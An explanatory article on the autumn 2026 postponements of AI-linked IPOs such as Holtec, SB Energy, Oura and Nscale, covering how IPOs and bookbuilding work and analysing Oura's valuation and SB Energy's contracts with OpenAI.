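# AI-related IPOs postponed in autumn 2026

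## The September 2026 postponements and the companies involved

In autumn 2026, several companies with some connection to the artificial intelligence (AI) boom postponed or cancelled an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. They included data centre developers, companies that rent out AI chips, a nuclear engineering group and a maker of smart rings. In an early report for the news site Semafor on 22 September, based on two of the delays, Goswami (2026) described investors' appetite for AI as "uneven at best".

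The two companies were SB Energy and Holtec. SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment group SoftBank, develops data centres and plans a very big one in Ohio for OpenAI. Holtec designs, services and operates nuclear plants. Both had postponed their listings after investors balked, according to the 21 September New York Times report that Goswami drew on. Goswami contrasted these postponements with a junk bond (one rated below investment grade) that SoftBank was offering to pay for its investment in OpenAI. Demand for the bond looked healthy. Goswami concluded that the "first-order" AI trades were holding up while fragility was emerging among smaller deals further down the chain.

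SoftBank is behind both the bond and the SB Energy listing, so comparing them is more informative than comparing deals by two unrelated companies. The bond money was to go into OpenAI, which is also the tenant for the whole Ohio site, according to 卜, in *全球最大数据中心融资遇阻！ 软银旗下SB Energy IPO延期，500亿美元估值遭质疑*, a Chinese summary of the Times report. Investors were willing to lend for the OpenAI investment but not to buy shares in SB Energy at the price it wanted. However, bondholders collect fixed interest and get their money back as long as SoftBank stays solvent, whatever happens to one data centre, while SB Energy's shareholders do well only if the company finishes the building and the rent comes in. Some of the gap in demand may therefore reflect the ordinary difference between debt and equity. Two delays and one bond are also thin evidence for a claim about a whole industry, though the later delays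 add to it.

### How an IPO works

Before an IPO, a company's shares belong to its founders, staff and a few private investors, who usually cannot sell them easily. In the IPO, the company sells new shares through banks to funds and individuals. After that, anyone can trade the shares on a stock exchange.

The main attraction of a listing is money that the company never has to repay. A listing also gives early investors a way to sell, and it can make borrowing easier. Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips, wanted to list partly to reach a wider range of lenders, according to people cited in *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. In exchange, a listed company has to let rivals, customers and journalists read its accounts, and investors revalue it every trading day.

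News reports may describe an IPO by the amount the company hopes to raise or by its valuation, which is the offer price multiplied by all existing shares, including those not for sale. SiliconANGLE's *AI data center builder Nscale reportedly seeking $3B IPO* gives the first figure for Nscale, $3 billion, and *AI cloud firm Nscale considers delaying $35 billion listing, The Telegraph reports* (Coglianese, 2026) gives the second, $35 billion. Together, these figures imply that Nscale would have sold a little under a tenth of the company.

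Five of the seven companies in the table below intended to list in the United States, where an offering usually begins with a confidential filing. The company sends a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. It can then work through the SEC's comments before it has to make its finances public (Wang, 2026, *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*). Switch, which operates data centres, had reached this stage when it postponed its offering. A company that stops at this stage reveals very little, because outsiders have not yet seen its accounts or a price.

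Next the company publishes the filing, a form called an S-1. Its main part is the prospectus, which sets out the company's finances and risks for prospective buyers. SB Energy published its filing on 1 September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *SoftBank-backed SB Energy files for U.S. IPO as AI turbocharges infrastructure demand* (2026), and submitted an amended version on 21 September, the day of the Times report. The regulator can keep asking questions after publication, so a delay does not always mean that investors refused to buy. Nscale also published its filing in September, and one of Wang's sources attributed part of its later delay to comments from SEC staff.

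The next stage is the roadshow, when managers and banks spend days or weeks presenting the offering to investors, normally starting with a price range. Holtec, which had filed in July, began its roadshow on 8 September and offered 50 million shares at $15 to $18 each, according to World Nuclear News' *Holtec postpones planned stock market launch* (2026). At those prices, the shares would have sold for $750 million to $900 million in total. During the roadshow the banks collect orders at different prices, a process called bookbuilding, and at the end they and the company agree on a single offer price. Holtec postponed its offering before setting that price. Oura, the maker of smart rings, came closer than any of the others, calling off its sale just hours before pricing, according to Chittum's *Is Anthropic the IPO market's last hope for 2026?* (2026).

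Trading normally starts the day after pricing, and companies waiting to go public watch it closely. If the shares rise, the funds that bought at the offer price have made money and tend to put some of it into the next offering. Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital, an IPO research firm, told Chittum that this is why he thinks one large success could revive the whole market. A bad first day has the opposite effect, because the buyers have lost money on a price that the banks and the company told them was fair.

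### Postponing and withdrawing

A company that stops its IPO before the first trade can either postpone or withdraw it. If it postpones, the plan or the filing stays in place, and the company can come back with updated figures when conditions look better. Withdrawing formally cancels the filing, so the company needs a new one to try again.

Holtec announced on 17 September that it was postponing its IPO and would keep evaluating the timing. It withdrew its application on 25 September, according to *AI公司的IPO，开始集体踩刹车了* (2026), a column on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Firmus, an Australian company that builds data centres for AI computing, withdrew on 9 October. SB Energy and Nscale kept their filings but moved their IPO dates.

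Withdrawing an IPO is more final than postponing it, though the practical difference can be small. A company that withdraws its filing faces some legal work and a delay of several months. A postponed filing goes out of date, because the accounts in a prospectus have to be recent, and the new listing date can keep moving, as SB Energy's did. In August, reporters said the company could list as early as September, according to 金融界's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026). The Times then reported a move to the middle or end of October. By 22 October, people familiar with the discussions were talking about December or the following year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. SB Energy had not withdrawn its filing, but it was no closer to selling shares than Holtec was.

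### Who pays whom

In writing of fragility "further down the chain," Semafor assumes an order among AI companies. That order is easiest to see by following the payments.

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the leading models. They collect money from subscribers, businesses and investors, and spend much of it on computing. Some of that computing comes from large cloud companies such as Microsoft and Google, which own data centres around the world and can pay for new ones with profits from other businesses. The rest comes from AI cloud companies, often called neoclouds, which rent out computing on AI chips and do little else. CoreWeave is the best-known American neocloud, and Nscale is a much younger British one. On 26 August Anthropic agreed to pay Nscale $45 billion for computing power, The Next Web (2026) reported. Nscale had first offered the same capacity to Microsoft, which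 pulled out over the summer, and to Google, which declined it. Large cloud companies can turn down such deals, but Nscale, which had roughly $33 million of revenue in 2025, needed a customer.

Most of the money goes to chips, which both kinds of cloud company buy mainly from Nvidia. Equipping one gigawatt of data centre with Nvidia-powered servers costs more than $50 billion, according to a profile of Nscale in The Information. The industry measures data centres by the power they draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Chipmakers therefore earn some of the largest profits in the chain, even though the money reaches them through cloud companies.

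Below the cloud companies are the data centre developers and operators, which find land, secure electricity, put up the buildings and lease them out. They include SB Energy, Switch and AirTrunk, an Australian operator owned by the investment firm Blackstone. Their tenant may be a cloud company, or an AI developer may rent directly, as OpenAI plans to do in Ohio. The last group supplies power and power equipment. It includes Holtec, with its reactors, and Caterpillar, which makes the roughly 1,000 gas-fuelled generators that Nscale intends to use to power its site in West Virginia.

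Some companies operate in more than one of these layers. Nscale and Firmus, for example, both build data centres and sell the computing inside them. Some suppliers also invest in their customers. Nvidia sells chips to Firmus and Nscale, owns 7.2% of Firmus, and took part in Nscale's funding round in March. SoftBank invests in OpenAI, which is due to pay rent to a SoftBank subsidiary.

In market slang, a "trade" is a bet that many investors make at the same time. A first-order AI trade most naturally means a bet on the top of this chain: the AI developers, chipmakers and large cloud companies, whose sales rise more or less directly with the use of AI. Much more has to go right for a bet on Holtec to succeed. People have to use more AI, developers have to order more computing, somebody has to build the data centres, and the operators have to choose nuclear power over gas. An investor who doubts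 any of these steps has a reason to avoid Holtec, even if they still have confidence in OpenAI.

Semafor also described the fragile deals as the "smaller" ones, which fits less well. Holtec hoped to raise less than $1 billion, which is modest by 2026 standards, but SB Energy wanted a valuation of $50 billion or more. Both companies were, however, far removed from the paying users of AI.

### The market before September

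The delays stood out because the year had started so well. IPOs raised roughly $137 billion in the first half of 2026, according to SEC figures that Chittum cites. The rocket maker SpaceX accounted for more than half of that, raising a record $75 billion in June, while all other companies raised about $62 billion. Investors were enthusiastic about other new listings too. The Renaissance IPO ETF, a fund that tracks newly listed companies, gained 42% in the second quarter, according to 虎嗅网's column.

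A company prepares an IPO for months, so the prices owners expected in September dated from that spring and summer. Analysts at Renaissance Capital thought this was the problem, writing that companies had prepared their deals with "price expectations that look too high" for a choppier market (quoted in Grice, 2026, *Since SpaceX's debut, hopes of a blockbuster IPO season have ground to a halt*). SpaceX had also become a less encouraging example by then, as its shares had risen about 19% on the first day but then drifted down for months.

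Bankers had expected a full autumn calendar. The season usually runs from early September to Thanksgiving in late November, and in 2026 the midterm elections fell in the middle of it, which gave companies a reason to list early. According to people who spoke to the Times, data centre companies were to account for about a third of new share issues in the rest of the year. On 1 September, the Reuters story about SB Energy's filing still referred to "surging investor appetite" for AI infrastructure. Seven weeks later Wang, also writing for Reuters, wrote that the autumn calendar for technology companies was "down to just Anthropic".

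Anthropic's own planned offering was part of the reason other companies had postponed theirs. Two of Wang's sources said that other companies were reluctant to compete with it for large investors' attention and money. A fund manager who expects to put a large sum into Anthropic in November may well pass over a data centre company in October, so a sensible banker would advise that company to wait. Such delays would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind about data centres.

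### The offerings from September to December

Each date below is when the company announced its decision or when reporters first described it, except Nscale's, which is the date of the latest report.

| Date (2026) | Company | Place in the chain | Sum sought | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September | Holtec | Power supplier; indirect tie to AI | $750–900 million | Postponed during the roadshow, withdrew on 25 September | World Nuclear News; 虎嗅网 |
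| 21 September | SB Energy | Data centre developer | Valuation of $50 billion or more | Moved from September to October, then considered December or 2027 | 卜; The Information |
| 29 September | Oura | Outside the chain; only loosely AI-related | Up to $2.2 billion | Postponed on the day of pricing | 虎嗅网; Chittum |
| 9 October | Firmus | AI cloud company and data centre developer | About A$7 billion | Withdrew its Australian listing | 虎嗅网 |
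| 13 October | AirTrunk | Data centre operator | About $1.5 billion | Paused its Singapore listing, possibly until 2027 | 虎嗅网 |
| 22 October | Switch | Data centre operator | Filing still confidential | Moved to later in 2026 | Wang |
| 3 December | Nscale | AI cloud company | About $3 billion | Moved to 2027, with March the likeliest month | SiliconANGLE; 东方财富网 |

Nscale's planned listing date slipped over several months. In August the company hoped to list as soon as September. By 22 October it planned to list later in the year, and on 10 November The Telegraph reported that executives were considering a pause until 2027, which Reuters could not immediately verify. The first-quarter date in the 3 December report is consistent with such a delay.

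Oura has the weakest connection to AI of the companies on the list. About 80% of its revenue comes from selling rings, and no AI developer pays it for computing, buildings or power. 虎嗅网 counts it among the AI companies because investors had come to associate it with AI. Its failure to list made other companies more cautious, but is weak evidence about the AI supply chain. Holtec is a borderline case. It has supplied equipment and services to more than 150 nuclear reactors worldwide, a business that existed long before the data centre boom, and its chief executive, Kris Singh, told the *Financial Times* that investors viewed the company as connected to data centres "rightly or wrongly".

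EG Group, a petrol station operator with no tie to AI, also postponed its IPO in the same weeks, as Grice reports.

Elice, a South Korean company that Reuters describes as an AI chip startup, is missing from the table for a different reason. It went ahead with its IPO. Wang lists it among the companies that shelved their plans, but Chittum had reported a day earlier that its shares fell 32% on their first day of trading. Chittum cited data from the research firm Dealogic showing that this was the country's worst debut for any company raising more than $100 million. Chittum's account is more credible because it is more detailed.

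## How an offer price is set and why Oura stopped its sale

Oura stopped its IPO on 29 September, the day it was due to set its price, although investors had ordered several times as many shares as it was offering. The steps of bookbuilding show how a company can have that many orders and still fail to sell at the price it wants.

### Building the book

Bookbuilding starts with a price range. The banks set it by comparing the company with similar listed companies, often by the ratio of market value to yearly sales, and by privately asking some large investors for their views. They then lower it slightly because buyers want compensation for owning a stock with no trading record. The company publishes the range in its prospectus but can set the final price above it if demand is strong or below it if demand is weak.

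Investors send in their orders once the roadshow begins. The simplest order is for a number of shares at whatever price the company chooses. A more careful investor sets a limit, for instance 500,000 shares at up to $41, or asks for more shares at $40 than at $44. The banks enter every order in the book next to the investor's name. They add up the orders at each price to see how many shares would sell at $40, $42 or $44. If the total is larger than the number of shares on offer, the offering is oversubscribed. Investors can still shrink or cancel their orders at this stage, and some ask for more shares than they want.

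For that reason the banks look closely at who is ordering. A long-only fund, such as a pension or mutual fund, buys shares to hold them. If it has met the managers and studied the accounts, it will probably keep its stake for years and may buy more when the price dips. A hedge fund may order the same number of shares only because new listings often rise on the first day, and sell them within hours. Banks remember which clients sold early or exaggerated their orders in earlier offerings, and give those clients' orders less weight. The multiple reported in the press usually counts those orders in full.

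On the last evening the banks recommend a price, and the company accepts or refuses it. They usually recommend less than the highest price at which the orders would cover the offering, so that buyers have a good chance of a gain on the first day. Once both sides agree, the banks buy the whole offering at that price, minus their fee, and resell it to investors straight away. If investors back out, the banks are left with the stock, so they have their own reason to distrust a price based on weak orders.

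The last step is the allotment, in which the banks and the company decide how many shares each investor gets. They do not have to treat all orders alike, so a long-only fund may receive most of what it asked for and a hedge fund only a tenth. The banks also tend to sell about 15% more shares than the offering contains. If the price then drops, they buy the extra shares back in the market, which helps support the price. If it rises, they use an option to buy the extra shares at the offer price from the company or its existing shareholders.

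### An invented example

Suppose a company offers 10 million shares at $20 each and receives orders for 40 million. The figures in this example are invented.

| Investors | Shares ordered | Shares they really want | Shares they would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-only funds | 4 million | 3 million | 3 million |
| Hedge funds | 30 million | 9 million | 1 million |
| Private clients and small investors | 6 million | 2 million | 1 million |
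| Total | 40 million | 14 million | 5 million |

The press would call this offering four times oversubscribed. Most of the excess comes from investors who order more shares than they want because they expect the banks to fill only part of each order. A hedge fund that wants 100,000 shares and expects to receive a quarter of its order asks for 400,000. News that the offering is popular inflates orders further, because investors then expect smaller allotments.

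Without the exaggeration, investors want 14 million shares, which is still more than the 10 million the company is selling. The banks give the long-only funds their 3 million, the private clients 2 million and the hedge funds the remaining 5 million. Over the first few days the hedge funds sell 4 million shares and the private clients 1 million, which puts half of the offering back on the market. The investors who wanted to own the company at $20 already have all the shares they want, so the price has to fall until new buyers appear.

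A lower price could solve this. Suppose that at $16 the long-only funds would take 7 million shares and the other investors would keep 3 million. Every share would then go to an investor who intends to hold it.

### Accepting less, selling less or stopping

The company in the example could cut its price to $16, but it would then raise $160 million instead of $200 million. The shares that founders, staff and early investors keep would also be worth a fifth less on paper. A price cut does not always save a sale, either. Firmus lowered its price before it withdrew.

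Alternatively, the company could keep the price at $20 and sell only the 5 million shares that long-term investors would buy. It would raise $100 million, which may be too little for its plans. With so few shares trading, a large fund would struggle to buy or sell a meaningful stake without moving the price. Early investors who had hoped to sell in the IPO would have to wait.

If neither option is acceptable, the company can stop the sale. It still owes its lawyers and accountants for months of work, and it goes without the new capital. Its competitors can read its accounts in the public filing, and future buyers will remember the failed attempt. Most withdrawn offerings never return to the market. The banks normally take their fee out of the money raised, so they earn little or nothing from a halted sale and have an incentive to argue for a lower price.

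In exchange, the company avoids having a public price. A private company's valuation comes from the last time investors bought its shares, perhaps a year earlier, and funds can often keep using that figure until another deal sets a new one. An IPO below that valuation would force them to write down their holdings and could make employees' stock options worthless. Some late investors also have contracts that entitle them to extra shares if the company lists below the price they paid, which reduces the other shareholders' stakes. Stopping the sale avoids all of this for now, even if everyone who followed it doubts the old valuation.

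### What Oura was selling

Oura opened its roadshow on 21 September, offering 50 million shares at $40 to $44. At the top of the range, the sale would have raised $2.2 billion and valued the company at $15.62 billion, according to Reuters' *Oura targets US$15.62 billion valuation in U.S. IPO* (2026). That valuation is fully diluted, so it includes shares that staff can still acquire through options and stock awards. Without them, the valuation would be about $14.1 billion.

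At a valuation of $15.62 billion, Oura was asking for roughly 11 times its annual sales. Its revenue for the twelve months to June was $1.4 billion, according to Renaissance Capital's *Oura Farming* (2026). Using only the $1.21 billion of revenue from the nine months to the end of June gives a multiple of about 13, which is too high because it leaves out three months of sales.

The multiple is lower still if Oura's forecast is right. Reuter (2026) reported in *Oura delays IPO*, for the trade site MedTech Dive, that the company expected revenue to grow 90% from $907.9 million in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September. That implies about $1.7 billion for the year and a multiple of around nine. It also implies that Oura sold about $515 million worth of rings and subscriptions between July and September, nearly two and a half times as much as in the same months of 2025. A new model, the Oura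 Ring 5, had contributed to the growth, so a buyer had to judge how much of that quarter's revenue came from the launch and would fade.

Most of the money from the sale would have gone to Oura's existing shareholders. Dina (2026) reports in *'Oura will not receive any proceeds'*, an article for The Next Web, that the company was selling 13.5 million of the 50 million shares and existing shareholders the other 36.5 million. At $44 a share, Oura would have collected about $594 million before fees and the shareholders about $1.6 billion. The shareholders would also have supplied all 7.5 million extra shares that the banks could sell. Dina calls sales by existing shareholders normal for a company that lists late in its growth but finds the proportion striking.

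Oura had already used one of the remedies, selling less, before it took any orders. Dina wrote that a month before the roadshow Oura had been aiming for $3 billion, and Renaissance Capital still expected more than $2.5 billion when Oura published its filing on 3 September.

### The orders

Shortly before the pricing date, Bloomberg's sources said investors had ordered about four times as many shares as were on offer, according to 赵 (2026) in *认购倍数高达4倍！“AI戒指”Oura IPO遇热捧*, published on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). The banks were to stop taking orders on the afternoon of Monday 28 September. If Oura had gone ahead, its IPO would have been the first US listing in nearly three months to raise more than $1 billion.

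After the halt, the press reported a higher figure for orders. Primack (2026), in *Smart-ring maker Oura delays $2 billion IPO* for Axios, cited a source familiar with the sale who put orders at around five times the offering. That is about 250 million shares, worth more than $10 billion at the middle of the price range. However, Primack added that this did not mean investors were willing to pay the top price. Orders limited to $36 or $38 a share would not have helped a company determined to get $42. People close to a cancelled sale also have an interest in making demand sound strong.

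Some of the demand was probably solid. Reuters reported at the launch that the drugmaker Eli Lilly had indicated it might buy up to $100 million of the shares, and the investment firm Dragoneer up to $300 million. Lilly had already made a $50 million investment in Oura that would convert into shares. Together they could have bought about 18% of the offering, although such indications are not commitments.

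The rest of the book may have been much weaker. On 22 October Wang of Reuters reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the offering had attracted little participation from long-only investors. If that is right, Oura, like the invented company, could report large orders but had few from funds that would still own the shares a month later. The claim rests on one unnamed person, but it fits an earlier Bloomberg report that some prospective buyers had stayed out because of the valuation. *Why Oura really pulled its IPO* (Chittum, 2026) relayed that report in *Fortune*.

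Wang's sentence about caution among other companies confusingly refers to "Oura's recent IPO", although Oura's shares had not started trading. When Oura postponed the sale, it said the SEC had not yet declared its registration effective, which must happen before a company can complete a US IPO. On 21 October, the day before Wang's article, Chittum still described the IPO as shelved. Wang must have meant the attempted sale, so the remark about long-only investors concerns the orders Oura received in September.

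### Oura's explanation and Ritter's

Oura attributed the postponement to market "uncertainty" and said it came "despite strong demand", according to the press release quoted in the Associated Press's *Smart ring maker Oura puts off initial public offering* (2026). Tom Hale, its chief executive, said the company had "the luxury of choosing our moment". Before the postponement, Goldman Sachs, one of the lead banks, had declined to comment on the orders.

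Jay Ritter, who directs the IPO Initiative at the University of Florida, is sceptical of explanations like this. "They always blame it on market conditions," he told Chittum, adding that companies never admit to unrealistic ideas of their own worth. Speaking about the autumn's cancelled IPOs in general, he said, "It's not that you've got a bad business model. It's a question of price." He said some companies had pulled their sales because they would not accept a lower valuation than they had hoped for.

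The two accounts can both be true. When interest rates rise, investors will pay less for profits that are years away, so a price that was reasonable in June can be too high by September. An owner will blame the market for what a buyer sees as a failure to lower the price. Primack's source gave both reasons, saying that Oura could not get the price it wanted, partly because of turmoil linked to bond yields and oil prices.

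It remains disputed whether the market was bad enough to explain the halt. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Chittum that it was "a little bit of a stretch" to blame the market, which Luria considered remarkably stable. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had risen more than 13% in 2026 and was within 1% of its record high. But the index tracks established companies, so it is an imperfect guide to demand for new ones. Renaissance Capital thought higher rates and yields had slowed IPOs in the third quarter.

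One weakness of Ritter's explanation is that any failed sale can be blamed on price, since almost anything sells if it is cheap enough. The explanation is useful only if Oura could have safely sold its shares at a price a reasonable owner might accept. Its last private round suggests that it could have tried. Investors valued Oura at about $11 billion in autumn 2025, or roughly $31 a share on Dina's fully diluted count of 355.75 million shares. Oura could have priced its shares as low as $35, well below its range, and still listed above that valuation. Protecting the last round's valuation is therefore a poor explanation for this halt.

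A better explanation for why Oura stopped its sale is that existing shareholders were selling most of the shares. Lowering the price from $42 to $35 would have cost them about $255 million and Oura itself about $95 million. A company that urgently needs cash may accept such a loss, but Oura had recently become profitable, and its investors had no evident need to sell that week. As Primack put it, the large share of insiders among the sellers "put a premium on pricing".

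Those same holders had recently had a chance to sell for much less. In January Oura was planning a tender offer, which lets existing shareholders sell some of their shares while a company stays private. The planned price was roughly 25% below that of the $11 billion round, according to Bloomberg's *Smart Ring Maker Oura Said to Plan Tender Offer at 25% Discount* (2026). Oura completed a $534 million tender offer in February. If it kept to the planned discount, shareholders sold at a valuation of about $8.3 billion, and seven months later the company asked the public to pay nearly twice as much. Fast growth justified part of the increase, but a fund manager could reasonably question the rest.

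Most of the evidence supports Ritter's view that Oura is not a bad business. Revenue in the nine months to June was 74% higher than a year earlier. The number of paying members had doubled to 5 million by the end of June, and about 85% of members were still paying after twelve months, according to Renaissance Capital. Some newspapers reported a loss of $924.3 million for those nine months, but The Next Web's *Oura’s $924m loss is the price of buying back its own shares* (2026) traces this to an accounting entry. Oura earned $60.8 million, then had to deduct a "deemed dividend" of $985 million to holders of its preferred shares. The deduction lowers the result for ordinary shareholders but is not a cost of making or selling rings.

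Luria also compared Oura to Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, and GoPro, which makes wearable cameras. Both went public with popular devices, and he said Oura was telling investors a similar story about health and fitness. By early October, Peloton's shares had fallen more than 82% from their offer price, and GoPro's more than 94%. The disagreement over Oura's price is largely about how long its growth will last. If its sales follow the same path as theirs once most interested people own a ring, 11 times sales is too much, and eight may be too.

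### Whether Oura is evidence about AI

Oura presented itself to investors as an AI company of sorts. Its filing describes a shift from smart rings to an AI-powered health platform with recurring subscriptions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Smart ring maker Oura files to go public* (2026). The app uses the ring's readings to produce more than 50 health measures and AI-generated advice. 赵's headline calls the product an "AI ring".

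Kat Siu of IPOX, which compiles stock indexes of newly listed companies, told Chittum that buyers could justify Oura's valuation if they saw it as an AI-enabled health platform, but that the valuation was "pretty hefty" for a plain ring manufacturer. Subscription sales support the platform view. They brought in $241 million in the nine months to June, 121% more than a year earlier, according to figures that SGI Europe (2026) compiled from the filing. But they were still only a fifth of revenue, and the investors who stayed away because of the valuation were presumably unwilling to pay a platform's price for a company that mostly sells hardware.

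That suggests that by September a company could not count on raising its valuation by adding AI to a consumer product. It is very weak evidence about demand for computing, which Oura does not supply. AI may have affected the sale indirectly, since Renaissance Capital listed worries about a slowdown in AI spending among the reasons for the weak third quarter, but such worries affect every company trying to list at the time.

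Oura is more useful as a comparison for companies in the AI supply chain. It was profitable and growing fast, and had no data centre to finance, but it still could not sell its shares at the price it wanted. Bamboo Insurance had shelved its IPO earlier the same month. Some of the trouble at SB Energy and the other data centre companies therefore probably came from owners' price expectations and a generally weak market for new shares. Semafor's explanation, that investors were losing confidence in the lower levels of the AI chain, could explain only the rest of the trouble.

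## SB Energy: large contracts and no data centre in operation

SB Energy was asking investors to pay mostly for data centres that did not exist, whereas they could judge Oura by what it was already selling. When SB Energy published its prospectus, it had $439 billion of signed contracts and no data centre in operation. Nearly all of that money was to come from OpenAI, most of it for a site in southern Ohio where construction had not started.

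SB Energy began in 2019 as a developer of solar farms and batteries. It turned to AI in 2025, when it bought Studio 151, which builds and runs data centres, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026). In June 2026 it operated about 2.2 gigawatts of solar power and battery storage in California and Texas, and it still earns nearly all its revenue from energy. One of its solar farms supplies a Google data centre in Texas, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026). The company had 223 employees when it filed, according to Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy*.

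SB Energy has tenants for three data centre sites with a total capacity of 8.8 gigawatts. The details below come from Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), an automated summary of the updated registration that the company filed on 19 November.

| Site | Tenant | Capacity | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos, Texas | SoftBank | 50 megawatts | Under construction |
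| Milam County, Texas | OpenAI | 753 megawatts | Under construction |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | OpenAI | 8,000 megawatts | Leased, construction not started |

These capacities count only the electricity that reaches the computers. Cooling and other equipment also use electricity, so the Ohio site requires about 10 gigawatts of generation to run 8 gigawatts of computing. News reports use both numbers for the same campus.

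SB Energy expects its first data centre revenue from Cosmos, according to the prospectus passages in Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026). The November filing put the start of lease payments in late 2026. But Cosmos is less than 1% of the planned capacity, and its tenant is SB Energy's parent company. Opening it would show that SB Energy can finish a small data centre, but would be little evidence that it can build one 160 times as large.

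### What $439 billion of contracts means

Backlog is the amount customers have agreed to pay for services the company has yet to deliver. Data centres account for about $430 billion of SB Energy's backlog. Spread evenly over 20 years, the whole backlog comes to about $22 billion a year, almost a hundred times the company's revenue of about $227 million in the twelve months to September 2026.

Revenue from SB Energy's existing business grew only 8% in the nine months to September 2026, according to Quartr. It had risen 66% in the first half, to $138.7 million, BNN Bloomberg reported. Together, the figures imply third-quarter revenue of about $38 million, less than half the $81 million of a year earlier. Nearly all the growth that buyers were being asked to pay for therefore has to come from data centres.

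Spreading the contract money evenly over time also makes it appear due sooner than it is. The prospectus includes a schedule of when SB Energy expects to receive the money. Zitron sets out this schedule in *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part Two)*, as part of a hostile analysis of the company.

| Period after the filing | Expected revenue | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| First and second years | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
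| Third and fourth years | $12 billion | $6 billion |
| Fifth and sixth years | $30 billion | $15 billion |
| Seventh and eighth years | $39 billion | $19.5 billion |
| Later | $357 billion | Depends on when each lease ends |

SB Energy should receive only $43 billion in revenue, about a tenth of the total, in the first six years. Breakingviews, the Reuters commentary service, found about the same proportion for the data centre contracts, according to 金融界. Over roughly the same period, SB Energy expects to spend $176 billion on construction and equipment. Even if it put all its early revenue into building, it would need another $133 billion.

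The IPO would have supplied a small part of the $176 billion. SB Energy hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion, and Nvidia had promised to buy another $3 billion of shares. Most of the rest would have to be debt, but lenders usually want a project's owners to put in some money of their own, which absorbs losses first. If lenders covered 90% of the total, SB Energy would still need $17.6 billion from shareholders or early rent. IPO buyers therefore had to expect that the company might sell more shares later, reducing their percentage stakes.

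At a valuation of $50 billion, investors would have paid about 220 times the past year's revenue, compared with the 11 times that Oura wanted. This multiple is a poor guide to whether the price was fair, because the valuation is based on data centres, while the revenue comes from solar power. The price looks low against the backlog, at 11% of the value of the contracts, but the backlog is revenue, and shareholders get only what remains after the company pays for the buildings, the debt and the running costs.

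Subtracting the $176 billion of construction costs from the backlog leaves $263 billion. As a rough illustration, if SB Energy borrowed $150 billion at 7% and repaid the principal in equal instalments over 20 years, it would pay about $110 billion in interest. That would leave $153 billion for running costs, taxes and shareholders, much of it in the 2040s. At 10% interest, only about $105 billion would be left. The loan is hypothetical and the calculation ignores interest during construction, but it suggests that a $50 billion valuation is neither absurd nor obviously cheap. The valuation depends heavily on SB Energy's interest rate and construction costs.

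Signed leases are still better evidence of future revenue than a sales forecast. OpenAI's lease in Ohio commits it for 20 years, while an Oura customer can stop using the ring at any time. But OpenAI pays only for capacity that SB Energy has finished, so delays would postpone the rent, and SB Energy would earn none from a building it abandoned. The prospectus warns that there is "no assurance" that the projects will be completed on time "or at all".

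SB Energy does not control everything it needs to finish the Ohio site. The first 800 megawatts, due in 2028, can run largely on the local utility's existing equipment. The rest, about nine-tenths of the site's computing capacity, depends on a tenant that can afford the rent and on new power supplies, most of them outside SB Energy's control. These supplies include 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation that SB Energy does not expect to own or operate. A SoftBank affiliate is developing the gas plant. According to the prospectus passages that Latitude Media quotes, the affiliate had not yet financed or built the plant and still needed permits. Local opposition to data centres could also delay the permits.

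### OpenAI, SoftBank and Nvidia

OpenAI is SB Energy's main customer, and also a shareholder and supplier. In January 2026 OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in the company, and OpenAI signed its first lease, for a data centre in Texas, as OpenAI (2026) announced. SB Energy in turn promised to buy at least $50 million of software and services from OpenAI by 2028. In August OpenAI signed 17 leases for the Ohio site. The purchase commitment and the number of leases come from the Wall Street Journal's report on a draft of the prospectus, as summarised in Chinese by 李 in *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证*.

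SB Energy also gave OpenAI warrants in return for OpenAI becoming a tenant. A warrant is a right to buy new shares at a fixed price, here one cent. The warrants cover about 4 million shares. OpenAI can claim about 1.73 million of them when the IPO closes and the rest as SB Energy's market value reaches certain levels, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion*. The warrants' estimated value rose from $3.6 billion in January to $5.5 billion at the end of June.

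The warrants are in effect a discount on the rent, paid in shares. At $5.5 billion, the discount is a little over 1% of the data centre contracts but 11% of a $50 billion valuation, and the other shareholders bear the cost because their stakes shrink. OpenAI also has a reason to want the IPO, since the shares it can claim on the closing date account for roughly $2.4 billion of the warrants' estimated value.

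Much of SB Energy's net loss of $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026 came from the warrants. The company records them as a liability, so any increase in their value counts as a loss, although no cash leaves the company. For the nine months to September, Quartr reports a smaller loss of $1.9 billion attributable to equity holders. That figure includes $1.2 billion from the warrants and about $600 million of stock-based pay. Without these and certain other non-cash items, the loss was $117 million.

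The warrants probably explain why the loss was smaller for nine months than for six, though the two totals may not cover exactly the same shareholders. The warrants' value rose by $1.9 billion between January and June, but the loss on them for the whole nine months was only $1.2 billion. If the figures are comparable, SB Energy valued the warrants about $700 million lower in its accounts at the end of September than in June. That would fit with investors' resistance to the share price in the same quarter.

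SoftBank controls SB Energy, rents the Cosmos site and is one of the largest investors in OpenAI, so it has an interest on both sides of the Ohio leases. If OpenAI paid less rent, SoftBank would lose money as the landlord's owner but benefit as an OpenAI shareholder. A fund that owned shares only in SB Energy would lose money with no offsetting gain. Nobody has reported that the rents are unfair, but outside shareholders would depend on SB Energy's directors to protect the company's interests if they conflicted with SoftBank's.

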